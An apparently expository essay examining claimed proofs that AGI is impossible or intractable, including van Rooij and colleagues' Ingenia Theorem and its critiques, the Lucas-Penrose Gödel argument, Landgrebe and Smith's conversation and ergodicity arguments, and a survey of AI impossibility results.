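To show that Dr. Ingenia's task is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues compare it with an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. Somebody promises that one of two things is true:

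- Some efficient program of at most k bits always predicts y correctly from x.
- No program of at most k bits, however slow, is right with a probability of more than ½ + 1/2^(n^c), where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

The problem is to determine which case holds. If c is ½ and n is 10,000, the extra term is less than 10⁻³⁰, so in the second case no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin.

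In *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, Hirahara (2022) proved that it is NP-hard to use samples to distinguish a source that some program predicts perfectly from one that no short program can predict at all. The program isn't given with the samples, and there are about 2ᵏ candidates to try. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, such as whether a school can fit all its lessons into the week. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give us a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, even one that uses random choices, but nobody has proved this.

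### How a learning method would solve the artificial problem

Suppose someone had a fast method M for Dr. Ingenia's task. To solve a case of Perfect-vs-Chance, we could treat each string x as a situation and the bit y as the only behaviour people would show in it. There are two possible behaviours, so the chance level is ½. We set the memory limit K to k, let M draw its samples, and wait for a program.

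Suppose M succeeds once in a hundred attempts, and its successful programs are right 51 per cent of the time. We run it 1,000 times and test each resulting program on a million new samples. If a perfect short program exists, the chance that all 1,000 runs fail is less than one in 20,000, so the best program will almost certainly score about 51 per cent. If no short program can beat guessing, none of M's programs can either, because they are all short. With a million samples, it is extremely unlikely that any of them reaches 50.5 per cent by luck. We can therefore tell the two cases apart by checking whether the best score is above 50.5 per cent.

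For larger n we may need more runs and more tests, but the number grows only polynomially, because M's chance of success and its advantage over guessing are non-negligible. A fast M would let us solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, and therefore every problem in NP. No such M exists under the standard assumption. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia Theorem.

### From the theorem to claims about AGI

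They aim the theorem at people who say AGI is both inevitable and near. They argue that building a human-like AI amounts to searching a space of possible programs. Anyone who says the search is bound to succeed in practice must have a feasible procedure that provably finds such a program if one exists. The theorem implies that there is no such procedure, so they consider it a logical contradiction to say that human-level AI is inevitable and coming soon.

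They also conclude that existing systems can only be "decoys" that fail to match human behaviour even approximately, because companies build them either with feasible procedures or by cutting short procedures that would have taken far too long. They expect rigorous tests to show this, however human the systems seem in casual use. They say the same of models of single abilities such as language or perception, because people can apply these abilities to an unlimited range of situations.

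They also argue that building a mind one part at a time would not help. If engineers could feasibly learn the parts and feasibly combine them, they would have a feasible way to learn the whole, which the theorem rules out.

### Two distributions with the same name

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy objected in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that D changes meaning between the description of the task and the proof. A version of his critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem.

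Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as a distribution that describes how people behave. Their proof, however, requires M to work on whatever distribution a case of Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, even if it has nothing to do with people. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn from every distribution that a computer can efficiently sample. It leaves open whether some fast method can learn from the one distribution that Dr. Ingenia cares about.

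As Guerzhoy points out, human behaviour is highly structured. The moves people make in chess have to follow the rules, and natural images have regularities that random patterns lack. A learning method may exploit this structure and fail on distributions without it.

He also shows that the same argument leads to a false conclusion about image recognition. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs used to train and test image recognition. If we replace "AGI" in the proof with "image recognition in ImageNet", every mathematical step stays the same, and we conclude that no program can feasibly learn to label the photographs. Neural networks learned to do this more than a decade ago. Van Rooij and colleagues could correctly reply that labelling photographs is far from human vision, but their proof only requires a program to do slightly better than chance.

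Hard problems often have easy special cases. Suppose a host must choose guests to satisfy a list of demands such as "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carl stays away". This is a version of the satisfiability problem, or SAT, which is NP-hard when demands can have three parts. That proof is correct, but it doesn't apply when every demand has at most two parts. This special case, called 2-SAT, is easy. "Ann or Bob comes" means that if Ann stays away, Bob must come, which may force other choices. The host can suppose that Ann stays away and follow the consequences. If they contradict each other, Ann has to come. If they don't, the host can keep these choices and move on to the remaining guests.

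Human behaviour may be an easy case for Dr. Ingenia because the bar is so low. A program that always replies "I'm not sure" has learned nothing, and nobody would call it human-like. But people might say this in far more than one situation in a thousand, so the program would beat chance in the example with a million behaviours. Van Rooij and colleagues could raise the bar to exclude it, and the theorem about arbitrary distributions would still hold because the task would only become harder. But they would still have to show that human behaviour is among the hard cases.

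Calling any single distribution intractable raises a further difficulty, because complexity theory measures how effort grows across infinitely many cases. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some program generates human behaviour. A "learning method" that ignored its data and printed that program would be very fast, provided the program fitted into the available memory. This doesn't help Dr. Ingenia, who doesn't know which program to print, but it shows that intractability must be a property of a whole class of distributions. Applying the concept to people therefore requires specifying which class human behaviour belongs to and what Dr. Ingenia may assume about it.

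### An AI shorter than an email

The memory limit K also matters more to the proof than it might seem to. In the cases that Hirahara proved hard, the perfect program computes a very simple rule. It looks at certain positions in x and outputs 1 if an odd number of them contain a 1. For instance, if the rule uses positions 1, 3 and 4, the output for 1011 is 1 because those positions contain three 1s.

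Finding a rule of this kind that fits all the samples is easy. Each sample gives one equation about which positions matter, and a computer can solve the equations by Gaussian elimination, the standard school method for simultaneous equations. But it is hard to decide whether a program much shorter than the obvious one would also fit, because many rules may fit the samples and only a few of them, if any, have a short description.

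The obvious program needs about n bits, one for each position, plus a fixed amount for the instructions. If K is comfortably larger than n, Gaussian elimination finds a program that Dr. Ingenia is allowed to use, so these cases are hard only when her entire AI has to be shorter than the description of a single situation. For example, an email of 1,000 characters takes about 8,000 bits, so an AI that answers such emails would have to take up less space than one of them.

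Engineers don't work under this limit. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves mention neural networks with tens of millions of parameters, and say that Dr. Ingenia can always buy more memory. They treat the extra memory as a new, larger K, but if situations stay the same length, a larger K can make a hard case easy. Situations could also be much longer than an email. If each one included everything a person had seen that year, its description might well be longer than the largest existing model.

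A different argument shows that some distributions stay hard to learn no matter how much memory is available. Cryptographers use pseudorandom functions, which anyone with a secret key can calculate quickly, but whose outputs look random to any efficient method without the key. Such a method can't predict new outputs noticeably better than chance, because it could then tell them from random ones. According to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant observed in 1984 that cryptographic assumptions lead straightforwardly to limits of this kind.

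So if the cryptographers' assumption is correct, no fast method can learn from every distribution, even with plenty of memory. But this assumption is stronger than the one about NP. Whether NP-hardness alone is enough when the learner may use longer programs is a major open question, and Hirahara describes serious obstacles to proving that it is. Guerzhoy also notes that it has been well known for decades that some functions can't feasibly be learned. Van Rooij and colleagues' new claim was that human behaviour is one of these functions, but they didn't prove it.

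### Barriers to a better proof

Guerzhoy doesn't claim that human-like AI is learnable, and he thinks someone could conceivably prove it intractable. But a proof would need an exact description of D, and nobody has one for human behaviour. Mathematicians can convert one problem into another only if both are defined mathematically, and "what people might do" has not yet been defined that way.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, faces the same difficulty with "human-level language generation". He suggests one possible standard, which is that people, including experts, can't tell a machine's language from a person's in any context. He acknowledges that not every sceptic would accept this. The standard also defines success by judges' reactions, and nobody knows how to include those in a reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance.

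A proof may not need a complete definition, though. As with other vague terms, it would be enough to find one exact feature that every reasonable description of human behaviour shares, and to prove that this feature makes learning intractable. One candidate is the ability to carry out algorithms. A person with pen, paper and enough patience can follow any program, so some of the records in D may be as hard to learn as the outputs of arbitrary programs.

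Guerzhoy considers this repair and finds several problems with it. People have a small working memory, so they usually write down the intermediate steps of a long calculation. Learning may be much easier if the data include those steps, and the task may be unnatural if they don't. For example, a one-time pad encrypts a message by combining it with a secret random string. No learner can predict the encrypted messages without knowing the string, but this is hardly a shortcoming in an AI, since people without the string can't predict them either. Another possible problem is that people carry out only known algorithms, or ones close to them, and that the training data contain code for these.

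When the instructions are part of the situation, the machine has even less to learn. A person who can follow written rules doesn't have to learn every algorithm separately, and Turing's universal machine shows that one fixed program can run any other. Dr. Ingenia would then only need to find that program or something close to it.

Any proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer some patterns over others before seeing the data. The No Free Lunch theorem makes such assumptions unavoidable, and some of them suit the world well. Convolutional networks, for example, apply the same small detectors all over a picture, which helps because a cat looks much the same in the corner as in the middle. A proof that human behaviour can't be learned would have to rule out every feasible method with a helpful bias, not just blind search. Guerzhoy concedes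 that we may never find a good bias for AGI, but nobody has proved that we can't.

Children learn to behave as people do from limited experience, which suggests that a suitable bias exists, although no child could solve Hirahara's problem. The human brain presumably gives them much of the bias they need. This doesn't show that engineers can find an equivalent, but anyone claiming a proof that covers every possible learner would have to explain why it doesn't apply to children.

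### How much can the authors defend?

The strongest defence of the theorem is to narrow its claim. In February 2024, before the paper appeared in the journal, Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website about language and literature, summarised the theorem as showing that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". On this reading, the theorem is about what a learner is guaranteed to achieve without prior assumptions about the source of its data.

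That is still a useful reply to the popular argument that a large enough neural network with enough data will learn to think like a person. The argument's premises are that human thinking is a form of computation and that large enough networks can represent any computation of a given size. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a suitable network may exist without any feasible way of finding it. The results about learning show that this happens for some sources of data. Anyone who makes the argument has to explain why human behaviour is easier to learn than those sources.

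Van Rooij and colleagues could also say that their idealised conditions make the task far easier than real engineering, so the real task must be at least as hard. Dr. Ingenia's perfect data do help, but in the formal problem her method gets only samples and a memory limit, and it has to succeed whatever the source is. Real engineers know that their data come from people and can design a system accordingly. Some systems also learn by practising, as when a chess program plays against itself, which gives them information that isn't in any record of human games.

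The argument about inevitability is partly sound, since nobody has proved that AGI must arrive, and Guerzhoy agrees. But few predictions are presented as resting on such a proof. People can be confident that engineers will develop better batteries without having a search procedure guaranteed to find them, let alone one that would work in any universe. The theorem refutes a guarantee that covers every possible source of data, so a forecast based on recent progress doesn't contradict it, though the forecast may still be badly wrong.

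The theorem also rests on the unproved assumption about NP, and Guerzhoy (2026) argues that sceptics who believe people are purely physical should be wary of relying on it. If producing beings with human-level language is intractable, he reasons, then either the assumption is false or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He overlooks the possibility that a problem is intractable in general but easy in a particular case, even though his own critique depends on it. Evolution also didn't learn from samples of human behaviour, so the Ingenia Theorem is compatible with both the assumption and our existence.

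### Can an experiment refute the theorem?

In July 2025, Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues described in *Nature* a model called Centaur, which predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. They trained one of Meta's Llama language models further on transcripts of 160 experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made more than ten million choices. Centaur predicted the choices of people whose data it had not seen, and in almost every experiment it did so more accurately than models psychologists had designed for the purpose.

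Critics doubted that this made it a model of the human mind. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could repeat lists of more than 200 digits in a memory test, whereas people usually manage about seven. This fits van Rooij and colleagues' prediction that stricter tests will reveal differences between machines and people. But other explanations fit the result equally well. For example, the training data may have covered too few kinds of experiment. And if every success is taken to show only that the test was too lenient, no result could count against the prediction.

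Centaur's failure on the memory test doesn't put it below Dr. Ingenia's standard either, because that standard compares a program with a random choice among all the behaviours the code can express. An ordinary chatbot that answers a question in a relevant English sentence does far better than a random string of letters. Van Rooij and colleagues write that existing systems "fail to meet the low standard set in the Ingenia Theorem", which is hard to believe for the situations in which people use these systems.

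They can still be right about the theorem, because it concerns what happens as situations become longer without limit. A method could produce programs that beat chance by 30 percentage points for situations of up to a trillion bits, with the advantage halving for every bit beyond that. It would look excellent in any test we could run but fail Dr. Ingenia's condition, because its advantage eventually becomes negligible. No finite set of results can show that a method keeps its advantage forever, so results from Centaur or any later model cannot refute the theorem.

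For the same reason, we can't use the theorem to predict what will happen at any particular length. The difficulty might become serious at a thousand bits or at a trillion, and van Rooij and colleagues need a figure of this kind to support their claim about the next few decades. Human lives are finite, so there is a limit to the length of the situations people have faced. A machine that did as well as people up to that limit would have matched them everywhere they have been tested, even if its performance collapsed beyond it.

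## Do other arguments about whether AGI is possible fix what they are about?

Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem is only about finding a human-like program by machine learning. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose went further, arguing from a theorem of logic that no program can match a human mind.

### Can people prove something that machines can't?

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent formal system strong enough for basic arithmetic cannot prove some true statements about whole numbers. A formal system consists of axioms and rules that a machine can apply, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

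For any such system F, Gödel showed how to construct an arithmetical statement G that is true exactly when F doesn't prove G. If F did prove G, it would also prove that G is provable, because checking a proof is a mechanical task that F can carry out. That amounts to proving that G is false, so F would be inconsistent. So a consistent F doesn't prove G, and G is therefore true.

In 1961 Lucas turned this into an argument about minds. Suppose someone claims that a certain machine reasons about arithmetic exactly as Lucas does. The statements it can prove are the theorems of some formal system F. Lucas constructs G for this system and sees that it is true, but the machine can't prove it. The machine therefore lacks an ability that Lucas has, and the same argument applies to any other machine. Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994),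 and concluded that the brain relies on some physical process that no computer can simulate.

So to match people, a machine would have to prove the Gödel sentence of the system that describes its own reasoning. No consistent machine can do this, but it isn't clear that people can either. The argument for G shows only that G is true if F is consistent. F can prove this conditional itself, but it can't prove its own consistency. Lucas therefore does better than the machine only if he knows that F, which is supposed to describe his own reasoning, is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection to an earlier version of the argument in 1960, and it is still the standard reply.

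Even skilled logicians can be wrong about whether a formal system is consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years on a formal system for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell told him that it contained a contradiction. Mathematicians are confident that the axioms they now use for arithmetic are consistent, so they accept the Gödel sentence for those axioms as true. But a programmer can add "these axioms are consistent" to a machine's axioms, and the machine can then prove that sentence too. The enlarged system has a new Gödel sentence that the machine can't prove, but nobody has shown that people could go on recognising such sentences as true forever.

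The philosopher C. H. Whiteley illustrated a similar limit on people with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true. Everyone else can assert it consistently, but nobody would conclude that Lucas therefore lacks general intelligence.

People who think the mind is a machine hold that some machine could have the same outputs as a human or a group of humans. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, quotes Stewart Shapiro's response: "What sort of machine? What outputs? And what sort of human?" A real mathematician writes down finitely many theorems in a lifetime, and a machine could print them from a table. Gödel's theorem becomes relevant only if we imagine a mathematician who lives forever and never makes a lasting mistake. A machine could fall short of this imagined mathematician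 and still have roughly the same breadth of ability as actual people.

### Conversation as a necessary condition

Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, require an AGI to converse as people do, which ordinary people clearly can. (Jobst Landgrebe is an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith is a different philosopher from the Smith who wrote about squeezing arguments.) They argue that no mathematical model can capture how people behave in conversation, so no program can implement such a model, and they conclude that AGI is impossible.

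More exactly, they require a machine to discuss an open-ended variety of topics without the other person having to make a special effort because it is a machine. They call this necessary for practical reasons. A robot that moves goods has to understand instructions and warnings, and a program that processes insurance claims has to understand letters.

*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) reports a common criticism of Turing's game, that a machine could be intelligent without passing it. That criticism doesn't apply directly to the requirement that a machine converse well, because a machine can do so while openly admitting that it is a machine. This requirement is plausible. But Landgrebe and Smith also want the machine to master conversation in full generality, including gestures, interruptions and the right length for a pause. This is too strict, because a blind person can't see a raised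 eyebrow and many people misjudge pauses.

To show why conversation is hard to model, Landgrebe and Smith describe a talk between Mary and Jack. In the seventh exchange, Mary says something that Jack can understand only by recalling the third. Her remark reminds him of an experience she knows nothing about, and his answer surprises her. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that conversations lack the Markov property. A process has this property if the probabilities for its next step depend only on its present state, and many standard models of processes over time assume it.

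We can avoid this problem simply by including everything said so far in the "present state", so that the third exchange is part of the state at the seventh. Language models use earlier text in this way, up to a limit. They can't consult Jack's private memories, but neither can Mary, and she can still answer him sensibly without predicting what he will say.

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that conversations vary too much for anyone to collect enough of them to train a machine. No collection could contain every possible conversation, but people learn to converse after hearing only a tiny fraction of them. Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that machines can't generalise from examples as people do, which doesn't follow from the number of possible conversations.

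### What chatbots have shown since

The evidence in 2019 supported Landgrebe and Smith. They observed that chatbots gave bland replies such as "I don't know" and became less coherent as a conversation went on. GPT-2, an early language model, had answered only 4.1 per cent of the questions in one test. Landgrebe and Smith predicted that most people would quickly notice when they were talking to a machine, because it has no intentions. They later expanded the argument into a book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. *In Our Own Image* (2024) points out that the book appeared in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT.

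The prediction has since failed for short typed conversations. In an experiment that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025, judges exchanged messages for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. When the researchers instructed GPT-4.5 to adopt a human persona, the judges picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. Millions of people now also discuss whatever topics they like with chatbots.

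This counts against the claim that no program could ever model this type of behaviour, because a chatbot is a program that produces it on a wide range of topics. But it doesn't show that machines meet the whole condition. A five-minute text conversation isn't long enough to show whether a machine would be good company for a year, and GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

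Landgrebe and Smith set aside the question of consciousness and asked only whether machines can interpret complex texts and take part in dialogue. If interpreting a text means responding to it appropriately, chatbots often do so. One could reply that chatbots don't understand what they write, as Rapaport, who thinks AGI may be possible, says of ChatGPT. But if interpreting a text also requires some further inner grasp of it, the requirement has changed, and the argument about mathematical models would have to show that a machine can't have that grasp.

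### Impossible, or not yet known how?

Rapaport's main objection is that the book moves between two meanings of "cannot". He calls one the epistemic cannot, which means that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems such as the brain. The other is the logical cannot, which means that no such method could exist. He argues that the book asserts the logical cannot but supports only the epistemic one.

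The halting argument is a proof of the second kind, because it derives a contradiction from assuming that some program solves the halting problem. Landgrebe and Smith cite it as an example of mathematical impossibility, but Rapaport finds no similar proof in their own case. Landgrebe and Smith argue instead that suitable models would require a revolution in mathematics beyond the invention of calculus, and that leading physicists have ruled this out. Rapaport replies that people before Newton and Leibniz could have said the same about calculus.

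Landgrebe and Smith also compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. A machine that produced more energy than it received would break the law of conservation of energy, so an engineer can reject a design for one without studying its parts. But nobody has identified a law that a machine with the breadth of human abilities would break.

Rapaport also objects that AGI may not need a perfect model. He distinguishes simulation, in which a machine produces the same results as a person by any method, from emulation, in which it also goes through the same internal steps. A calculator simulates someone doing long division if it gives the same answers, whether or not it follows the same steps. There is also no single human level to reproduce, because people's abilities vary, and a machine only has to fall within their range. Landgrebe and Smith require self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical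 proof, but no human driver is that reliable.

Landgrebe and Smith deny that they demand perfection. In their view, mathematics can't model human intelligence exactly enough to be useful, so allowing an imperfect model doesn't help. The dispute depends on what counts as an adequate model. If "adequate" means good enough to predict exactly what a particular person will do next, no adequate model is likely, but AGI doesn't need one. If it means good enough for a machine to do a person's job about as well as the person, proving AGI impossible requires showing that no partial model can reach that standard. Forecasters can't predict the weather a year ahead, but their partial models of the atmosphere are good enough to help people decide whether to take an umbrella tomorrow.

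### The answer of October 2026

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate their argument and respond to objections. They don't name Rapaport, but one of their concessions bears directly on his distinction. They accept that a computer might in principle be able to simulate a brain, but they claim that people can't obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions the simulation would need.

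The formal part of the argument is about ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same averages as looking at many cases at once. The argument uses a gamble from the economist Ole Peters to illustrate what happens when a process is not ergodic. In each round, a gambler's wealth rises by 50 per cent or falls by 40 per cent, with equal probability. Averaged over many gamblers, wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. But a win and a loss together multiply one gambler's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 rounds, the expected value of a £100 stake is about £13,000, but a gambler with 50 wins and 50 losses has about 52 pence.

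Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and the world it deals with are both non-ergodic, so the situations a machine meets after training will always differ from its training data. They conclude that good results in training can't guarantee good results later. They are right that there is no guarantee, but a machine can succeed without one, as people often do when they start a new job.

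Non-ergodicity also doesn't by itself prevent modelling, since a few lines of arithmetic describe the gamble completely. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example doesn't carry over to real complex systems, which they think lack the necessary recurring patterns. Their argument then depends on how many useful patterns human behaviour has, which no theorem about ergodicity settles.

Landgrebe and Smith describe themselves as strict materialists and define intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation. So on their view at least one kind of physical system is intelligent, and their argument has to rely on a difference between brains and machines. They say the difference is that engineers can't build an intelligent machine without a mathematical model of the whole system. But engineers don't write equations for conversation before they train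 a chatbot. Landgrebe and Smith noted in 2019 that training can produce models that people could not build by hand. They also allowed that something without human DNA or neurons might evolve the ability to converse.

Landgrebe and Smith also reject high test scores as evidence of general ability. One of their examples is SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. OpenAI audited 138 of the problems and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. These flaws are a good reason not to rely on scores from that benchmark, but Landgrebe and Smith admit that a bad test doesn't show that the machines lack the ability.

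Landgrebe and Smith make one testable prediction, that machines won't cope with sequences of words or symbols absent from their training. Taken literally, this is already false, because most long questions people type into a chatbot are new sequences. If the prediction is about new kinds of situation, GPT-6 Astra's scores on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 are some evidence against it. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that Astra's developers had seen similar puzzles. To settle the matter, they would have to specify in advance how different a situation must be to count as new.

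### The infinite choice barrier

In 2025 Max Schlereth published what he called a proof that AGI is impossible. He uses a familiar definition of AGI as a system that performs all cognitive tasks at or above the human level. But his theorem compares the system's answers with the best possible answers rather than with human answers. According to the theorem, for every program and every size of error, some problem exists on which the program's answer is at least that far from the best one. He calls this the infinite choice barrier. He assumes that the problems form an infinite set that no program can list in full.

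His proof sketch relies on Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it is nearly perfect on all the problems. He concludes that no program is nearly perfect, but this doesn't follow. Rice's theorem also implies that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it adds correctly, yet some programs do.

The theorem is also false as he states it. No program can list all the programs that run forever, so the set of these programs meets his assumption. Suppose each problem is to say whether a program from this set stops or runs forever. The best answer is always "runs forever", so a machine that prints this every time makes no errors.

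If we also include programs that stop, the halting argument does prove that no machine can answer every question correctly, but people can't either. Schlereth believes people can decide such questions where algorithms can't, but grants that they "may still be wrong". A machine that also decides and is sometimes wrong would then match people.

He also argues that a machine with a finite set of symbols can't invent a new concept, so one trained only on Newton's physics could never arrive at Einstein's idea of relative time. But Einstein explained relative time in ordinary German, using the same alphabet as Newtonians. A finite set of symbols allows infinitely many combinations, and a new concept can be one of them.

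### Which impossibility results have proofs?

Many theorems set limits on AI. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) list more than 40 claimed results that they consider relevant and mark each as proved, not proved, or proved without full rigour. None of these results states that AGI is impossible. The table gives a selection, with the main qualification for each.

| Claimed result | Verdict | Qualification |
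|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem | Proved | Covers only tests that must work for every program |
| Arrow's theorem about voting | Proved | Covers only rules that must meet all his conditions |
| Nobody can always recognise in advance that a superintelligence will harm people | Proved | Follows from Rice's theorem, so has the same limit |
| Nobody can predict precisely and consistently what a superhuman AI will do | Not rigorous | "Superhuman" has no stated definition |
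| People can't safely control a superior intelligence | Not rigorous | The proof uses degenerate conditions |
| Some AI decisions have no explanation that is both fully accurate and comprehensible | Not proved | Treats an explanation as a mathematical proof |

A vague word doesn't always weaken a result. "Harm" is vague, but Rice's theorem covers every behavioural definition of it that some programs meet and others don't. By contrast, the proof about prediction needs a particular definition of "superhuman" to reach its contradiction, and the paper doesn't include one. Brcic and Yampolskiy add that the proof doesn't rule out predictions that are imperfect but good enough to be useful.

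The result about control sets a condition that people don't meet either. Its proof relies on self-referential commands, such as an order to disobey. Brcic and Yampolskiy observe that it would apply equally to controlling any sufficiently complex person, even oneself. Most people control themselves well enough to keep a job, so the proof must use a stricter sense of control than the ordinary one.

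In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy assume that intelligent behaviour is computable. Lucas and Penrose deny this, so the survey can't be used against them without a separate argument for the assumption, which usually starts from the brain.

### From brains to machines

Landgrebe and Smith set out a version of this argument in order to reject it. The brain is a finite physical system, and the laws of physics determine how it changes. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. If he is right, a computer can simulate a brain. Since brains give people their breadth of ability, a computer could have that breadth too.

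Deutsch's principle is much stronger than the Church-Turing thesis, which is only about what people can calculate by following rules. Landgrebe and Smith are right that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture about physics and not a theorem. Penrose rejects it, at least for ordinary computers, because he thinks the brain uses physics that no program can reproduce. Most scientists find his proposal unconvincing, but that doesn't prove the brain is computable.

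The argument doesn't require a perfect simulation of any particular brain. Small errors in a simulation of Ada's brain might grow until the simulated Ada ordered tea while the real one ordered coffee. The simulation would then predict Ada's behavior poorly, but it could still behave like a normal person. Landgrebe and Smith object that simulating one brain would give us only one possible course of events and no way to predict an open environment. But one person's life is also only one course of events, and people can't reliably predict an open environment either.

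The argument needs a further premise, that a simulation of the brain would have the abilities in question. A simulated calculator gives real answers, whereas a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. Conversation and mathematics seem more like the calculator, because only the words or symbols produced matter. If AGI has to be conscious, the premise is much more controversial, and a simulation's behaviour wouldn't settle it. A simulated brain would also need a simulated body, or a robot, to supply it with sights and sounds and carry out its decisions.

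Even if all these premises are true, they don't cover every definition of AGI:

- If AGI means doing what one ordinary adult can do at a desk, with no limit on time or computing power, a simulation of such an adult would qualify.
- If it means a total of 100 on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, simulating an ordinary adult isn't enough, because few if any people have mastered every ability on it.
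- OpenAI's charter requires systems that outperform humans, while an exact simulation of a worker would only equal that worker.
- Level 5 in the scheme by Morris and colleagues requires a machine to be better than everyone, so copying people can't show that it is possible.

A definition that includes speed or cost has another problem, because it can exclude a machine that would eventually give the same answers as a person. If simulating one second of brain activity took a year, the machine would need two years to answer a question that a person answers in two seconds, so it would fail Majumdar's definition under any realistic budget.

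A shorter argument avoids Deutsch's principle. A human brain is a physical object with human breadth, so the laws of physics allow such objects. If "machine" can mean any physical object that people make, including one they grow from living cells, this shows that the laws of physics don't forbid AGI. But Turing deliberately excluded people grown from cells when he limited his question to digital computers. For digital computers, the argument again needs the premise that a program can reproduce what the brain does.

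### Possible in principle

The claim that a digital computer could in principle simulate a brain means only that some program would do it, given enough time and memory. Finding or running that program may be impossible in practice. Landgrebe and Smith estimate that an exact quantum description of a brain would involve about 10²⁶ particles, whose starting state nobody can measure. The usual way to simulate quantum particles exactly on an ordinary computer becomes impractical with far fewer particles. Simulating 300 particles with two possible states each can require 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

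A much coarser simulation might be enough, just as simulating a calculator doesn't require tracking every atom in it. But nobody knows how much detail about the brain matters, and the argument from physics doesn't help us find out. The argument also isn't limited to simulations. Engineers might build an AGI that works nothing like a brain, just as they built aeroplanes without copying feathers. The difficulty of simulating a brain would then be a poor guide to how hard AGI is to build.

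Human brains show that a physical object can have the range of human abilities while weighing about a kilogram and a half and using roughly as much power as a dim light bulb. AGI therefore doesn't have to be enormous or use a lot of energy. But evolution took billions of years to produce human brains, and their existence doesn't show that engineers can achieve the same range with silicon chips within any particular time.

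Chess shows the difference between what is possible in principle and what people can do. Under rules that limit the length of a game, the number of possible games is finite, so a program that plays perfectly must exist. In principle, we could find it by working backwards from every possible ending, but there are more than 10⁴⁰ legal positions, and nobody has come close to checking them all. The proof that perfect play exists was just as sound before anyone had built a computer, and it gives no reason to expect a perfect program by a certain year. Likewise, the argument from brains would be just as sound whether the first AGI arrived next year or in ten thousand years.
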